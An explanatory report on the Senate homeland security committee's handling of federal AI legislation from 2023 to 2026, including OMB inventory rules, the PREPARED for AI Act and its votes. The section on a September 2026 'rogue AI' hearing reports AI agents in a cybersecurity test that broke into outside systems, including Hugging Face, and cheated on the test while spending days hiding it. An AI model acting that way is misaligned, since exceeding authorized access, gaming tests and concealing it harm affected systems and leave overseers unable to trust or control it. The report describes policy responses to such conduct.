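OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their inventories by December 22, 2025 and post a public version by January 28, 2026. The form has about two dozen fields, including the problem the AI is meant to solve, the vendor, the data behind it and whether it uses personal information. High-impact uses already in full operation have nine more fields, on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals. An agency can withhold information for legal reasons, but not to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment.

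OMB lets agencies report 20 everyday uses of AI collectively, such as drafting documents and sorting email. The list includes AI in word processors and map applications, even though the statute's definition of an "artificial intelligence system" excludes those products. The inventory section instead refers to "use cases," which the law does not define, and OMB read that term broadly enough that agencies could not omit these uses.

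VA reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half of the government's 445, according to Government Executive (2026). VA's uses include a voice bot for call centers, a tool that summarizes clinical data and a cybersecurity product that detects unusual behavior and responds automatically. OMB lists cybersecurity as an everyday use, so VA might have reported that product collectively if it had not rated the product high-impact. VA's large share may reflect its hospitals, or VA may apply the label more readily than other agencies do.

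In the inventory that GAO audited, VA listed the development stage of some of its AI as "FDA approved." The department explained that none of the choices fit and there was no "other" option. OMB's form now offers pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. Better forms can prevent that kind of error, but they don't show whether an agency tested its AI well. OMB checks submissions against its required fields, and the statute does not assign anyone to check the answers.

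### How many uses agencies report

The number of AI uses reported by agencies has risen quickly. FedScoop gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and the latest total comes from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that reconstructs the register from OMB's consolidated file.

| Inventory | Reported uses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 1,241 | 20 agencies; includes 353 uses not disclosed to the public |
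| 2023 | About 700 | Consolidated public list |
| 2024 | 2,133 | Public uses at 41 agencies |
| 2025 | 3,611 | OMB's consolidated file, including retired uses |

The apparent drop in 2023 is at least partly due to a change in what the figures count, and better reporting may explain part of the later growth. Comparing the same agencies across years is more reliable. Citizens Against Government Waste's *Artificial Intelligence The Smart Play Is Stay Out of the Way* quotes a July 2025 GAO comparison of 11 agencies, where AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024 and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

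The 2025 total is also a poor measure of how much AI agencies run, because it includes 1,479 uses still in development or acquisition, 440 pilots and 314 retired uses. Another 1,040 were in operation, compared with about 200 in fiscal year 2022. The remaining 338 do not appear under any of the four stages.

The inventory requirement will lapse around the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it, as a later bill from the committee would have done. Most agencies would still have to publish inventories under the 2020 executive order, as long as presidents keep it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other independent regulators are exempt from that order and could stop publishing theirs.

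## The PREPARED for AI Act and the committee under Rand Paul, 2023–2026

After Rob Portman left and Rand Paul of Kentucky became ranking member, Peters had to look elsewhere for Republican cosponsors and found some of them outside the committee. In 2023 and 2024 the committee approved three of his larger bills on agencies' use of AI, by votes of 10–1, 10–2 and 8–3, but none became law.

### Hearings and two bills in 2023

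Peters held a series of hearings on AI in 2023. The third, in September, was about how the government buys AI. According to the committee's *Peters Convenes Hearing to Examine How Federal Government Purchases Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, he raised the risk that companies would train commercial models on federal data. He also pointed out that AI tools keep changing after an agency buys them, so a check at the time of purchase is not enough. By then, the committee had approved two of his bills.

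Peters introduced the Transparent Automated Governance Act in June 2023 with two Republicans, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mike Braun of Indiana. The bill would have required agencies to tell people when they were dealing with AI or another automated system, or when an agency had used one to make a critical decision about them. Anyone harmed by such a decision could have appealed to a human reviewer. Peters's office cited a study of an Internal Revenue Service system that was more likely to recommend Black than white taxpayers for audits. An appeal could correct one person's audit, but it would not expose that kind of pattern, which is visible only across many cases.

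The committee approved the bill 10–1 on June 14. Paul cast the only no vote, and MeriTalk quotes him as saying it would "lead to an expansion of the Federal bureaucracy."

The AI LEAD Act, which Peters introduced in July with John Cornyn of Texas, would have put a Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board in every agency and created a council of the officers. Paul said the bill seemed like a good idea "on the surface" but that agencies should not get new money for the posts, MeriTalk reported. He proposed having the law expire after two years instead of five.

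*Business Meeting on July 19 and July 26, 2023* (Kilbride, 2023), the chief clerk's record of the votes, shows that Paul's amendment failed 5–10 on July 26. Three of the Republicans who supported it (Rick Scott, Josh Hawley and, by proxy, Ron Johnson) then supported the bill. Only Paul and Roger Marshall of Kansas opposed the bill, so most of the committee's Republicans were willing to have Chief AI Officers.

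The committee did not file its report on the AI LEAD Act until September 10, 2024, according to GovInfo's *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act*, which lists no passage by either chamber. By then OMB had required Chief AI Officers by memorandum, and the bill would mainly have protected those positions from elimination by a later president for five years. In November 2023, the committee also reported a smaller Peters bill to train federal managers in AI.

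### The PREPARED for AI Act

Peters introduced the PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) on June 11, 2024, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who did not sit on the committee. The name stands for "Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment." The AI LEAD Act mostly created posts, but this bill also specified what agencies would have to do before using AI for important decisions.

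The committee's report on the bill, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), gives three examples of harm. Software used in several states to assess drug addiction wrongly denied painkillers to patients in severe pain. An immigration court's translation tool contributed to the wrongful denial of asylum to an Afghan refugee. A mortgage approval algorithm turned down applicants of color whose backgrounds were similar to those of white applicants. Only the translation tool is clearly a federal use of AI that the bill would have covered. The mortgage example involves the Federal Housing Finance Agency, an independent regulator, and the committee removed independent regulators from the bill.

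That was one of several changes Peters made in a substitute text before the vote. The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) prints both versions, and most of the changes made the bill less demanding for agencies.

| Subject | As introduced | As approved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulators | Covered | Excluded |
| OMB's role | Ensure that agencies comply within a year | "Facilitate" compliance, with no deadline |
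| Contracts for high-risk AI | Agency has the right to suspend use if risks become unacceptable | Agency "may consider" suspending use if risks outweigh benefits |
| Full inventories, including sensitive and classified uses | Sent to Congress every year | Sent to Congress on request |
| Uses withheld from public inventories | Number of sensitive uses | Number of sensitive and classified uses, with an unclassified summary of each |

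### One system, step by step

Suppose that the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to buy software that recommends whether to grant a veteran's disability claim. Under the approved text, it would have had to do the following:

1. Name a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI Governance Board, without which it could not buy or develop any AI at all once 120 days had passed. VA's deputy secretary would chair the board, with the Chief AI Officer as vice chair, and neither could delegate the job. Every large agency needed a board like this.
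2. Decide whether the use was high risk. The label applies when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to important services. Software that recommends denying claims probably qualifies. VA could argue that software which only collects medical records does not, so a lot depends on how the agency describes its own process.
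3. Put certain terms in the contract. The vendor would disclose the software's purpose and risks, report failures and their causes, and keep nonpublic VA data separate from other data. VA would keep its rights to the data, including protection against the vendor using it to improve commercial products. The vendor would also have to document the training data, the test methods and the known limitations.
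4. Test the software in real working conditions, train employees to recognize when they should override it, decide how far humans must be involved, and tell veterans in plain language about decisions made with AI.
5. Decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Oddly, the bill did not expressly forbid VA to go ahead if the answer was no. It said that the agency "may decide to reevaluate" the use.
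6. Keep testing after launch, review the safeguards at least once a year, and have a procedure for shutting the software down. If the software malfunctioned and a veteran wrongly lost benefits, VA would have to notify the vendor and work on a fix, unless the head of the agency waived this in writing.

The bill did not give that veteran an appeal to a human reviewer. The Transparent Automated Governance Act would have, so the two bills would have worked better together.

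The bill let an agency's leaders waive any of the steps required before deployment, for one use at a time, if they found in writing that the step would increase risks overall, seriously impede critical operations or harm national security. The agency had to send the waiver to OMB and Congress within 15 days. After one year the waiver expired, and the agency had to comply or stop using the system. These conditions were fairly strict, but the bill didn't say what OMB should do if it found a waiver improper.

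The bill's deadlines were poorly coordinated. The testing rules would apply to new high-risk systems after 18 months, but apparently to systems already in use after only 270 days. Agencies also had to have the new contract terms in place within a year, three months before the deadline for updating the government's general purchasing rules.

### Bans, inventories and purchasing pilots

The bill banned three uses outright, with no waiver:

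- reading emotions from a person's face, with the potential to act against that person;
- using biometric data such as faces or voices to infer traits like race, religion or political opinion and acting against people on that basis, with an exception for estimating age in child sexual abuse investigations;
- scoring people's trustworthiness or social standing from their behavior or personality in ways that may lead to discrimination.

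The ban's qualifications might have exempted an agency that analyzed facial expressions only for research and could not act on the results.

The bill would have required agencies' public AI inventories to state whether the agency built or bought each system, its risk level and the reason for that rating. For high-risk uses, the inventories would also have listed the types of sources behind the training data. An agency would no longer have been able to withhold a use as "sensitive" just because it came from a contractor. Because agencies would have rated their own risks, the bill also provided some check by having the Comptroller General report every year for five years on whether they were classifying their uses properly.

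The bill also offered agencies two optional ways to buy technology, neither limited to AI. In the first, companies would have up to a year to prove an idea and up to another year to test it on a small scale before an agency paid for full use, with each contract capped at $25 million. The second covered research and prototypes, with each contract capped at $10 million. Each option would have expired five years after regulators wrote the rules for it.

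CBO estimated that the bill would cost $86 million from 2025 to 2029, with $77 million for these pilots and $9 million for writing policies and reports. The estimate is rough because CBO assumed that agencies would sign one contract of the maximum size in each program every year. It has no separate line for testing high-risk systems, which might have cost agencies a good deal more.

### The vote of July 31, 2024

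The committee approved the bill 8–3. All eight members on the Democratic side voted yes, and Paul, Lankford and Scott voted no. The other four Republicans, Johnson, Hawley, Marshall and Mitt Romney, opposed it only by proxy. Most of the other bills considered that day drew one no vote or none. The 2019 AI bills had passed the committee by voice vote.

None of the opponents explained their votes. In the recording published by Forbes, Peters asks whether anyone wants to speak or offer an amendment, and nobody does. Paul had filed seven amendments and Lankford two, according to *Business Meeting on July 24 & 31, 2024* (Kilbride, 2024), but neither senator offered any. The committee's written report includes no minority views.

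Cost is the closest thing to a stated reason. A few minutes earlier, during the vote on a cybersecurity bill, Paul had complained that the bills the committee had passed that year totaled $10.5 billion, and said this was largely why "we'll oppose several of these bills." Cost may explain his own vote, but it doesn't explain the votes of the other six Republicans, who all supported the cybersecurity bill. Five of the six had also supported the AI LEAD Act a year before.

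The more likely explanation is that this bill required much more of agencies. It would also have written into law an approach close to that of Biden's AI order, three months before a presidential election. But this is a guess, because the senators gave no reasons.

Supporters had no public objections to answer, but some of Peters's changes look like attempts to win over skeptics, such as protections for small businesses and a report on AI uses so low in risk that agencies could adopt them more easily. The committee's *Peters and Tillis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government* did not list IBM as a supporter, but IBM had joined by the time of the committee's *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*. IBM argued that federal purchasing power could "set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI." The Center for Democracy and Technology,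 a civil liberties group, argued for the bill on value for money as well as rights, saying that the safeguards would help agencies make smarter purchases.

A committee aide said Peters would pursue the bill on its own or as part of a larger one, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish federal AI acquisition guardrails*. The committee filed its report on December 16, 2024, less than three weeks before the Congress ended. The Lobby's *PREPARED for AI Act* shows that the bill reached the Senate calendar that day and went no further.

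### Paul as chair

Paul became chair in January 2025 with other priorities. At the July 2024 meeting, he had urged the committee to spend more time on preventing a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak. *Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Advances Legislation and Nominations*, a committee announcement of 15 bills approved while he was chair, begins with his Risky Research Review Act.

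There is no sign that the committee has voted under Paul on any AI bill comparable to the PREPARED for AI Act. There is also no sign that Peters has reintroduced the PREPARED for AI Act, the AI LEAD Act or the Transparent Automated Governance Act. A 2026 House bill on GovInfo uses the AI LEAD Act's full name for a subtitle in a title on federal AI governance and purchasing. The Senate has continued to refer AI bills to the committee, including the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act on January 15, 2026. ModernAction's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* lists no scheduled vote on that bill.

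Paul opposed Peters's bills, but he was not a reliable ally of the AI industry. In June 2025 he opposed a House Republican proposal to block enforcement of states' AI laws for ten years, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). Hawley opposed it too. Paul's stated objections to the 2023 bills were about federal bureaucracy and spending, which is consistent with leaving states free to regulate AI.

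### The hearing on rogue AI agents

On September 30, 2026, one of the committee's subcommittees, chaired by Hawley, held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks." The subcommittee's official subjects are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Several companies had disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems, including government websites.

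The main case was a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

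The other witnesses wanted quite different things from Congress:

- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wanted outside researchers to have employee-level access while companies develop their models.
- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted companies to disclose incident logs and how they divide computing power between safety research and other work.
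- Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, wanted strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, wanted better information sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

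Gaudette's proposals fit the committee's jurisdiction best because the main civilian cybersecurity agency is part of DHS. The other proposals concern private developers, whom the committee can investigate more easily than it can regulate.

Hawley was most interested in liability. Around the time of the hearing, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause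 damage.

The developer rule addresses a problem that Ohm raised at the hearing. Hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when no human told the agent to break in. The rule depends instead on whether the company took reasonable precautions, which avoids the question of what the agent intended. It is weaker than strict liability, because a company that took those precautions would not have to pay.

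Most of the Republicans who spoke were closer to President Trump than to Hawley. The day before, Trump had announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, which he called "morally binding." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Scott and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to keep up with China, while Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency and incident reporting. Hawley was scathing about companies that wanted an exemption from antitrust law. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* quotes him as saying, "No, to them colluding any further."

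Democrats mostly wanted mandatory safety standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, said voluntary commitments would not be enough. But Peters shared some of the Republicans' worry about China and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place." Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that the Chinese government would let AI agents operate without control, since it censors the internet so heavily.

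OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The company said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

The Hawley–Murphy bill probably went to the Judiciary Committee, which handles criminal law. The Lobby's *AI LEAD Act* shows that the Senate had sent Judiciary another AI bill in September 2025, which shares only its name with Peters's AI LEAD Act. If the Hawley–Murphy bill went there too, Hawley used a subcommittee with no power over his bill to build support for it.

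### January 2027

Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, so Paul will lose the chair. Peters, who did not run for reelection, and Tillis are leaving the Senate, so the PREPARED for AI Act will need new sponsors in both parties if anyone revives it.

*Business Meeting on May 19, 2026* (Kilbride, 2026) lists Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire directly after Peters among the committee's Democrats. Democrats usually choose chairs by seniority, so she is the most likely successor, though the party had not formally decided by early December. She voted for the AI LEAD Act and the PREPARED for AI Act, and has sponsored legislation to expand the federal cybersecurity workforce. She does not appear to have announced any plans for the committee's work on AI.
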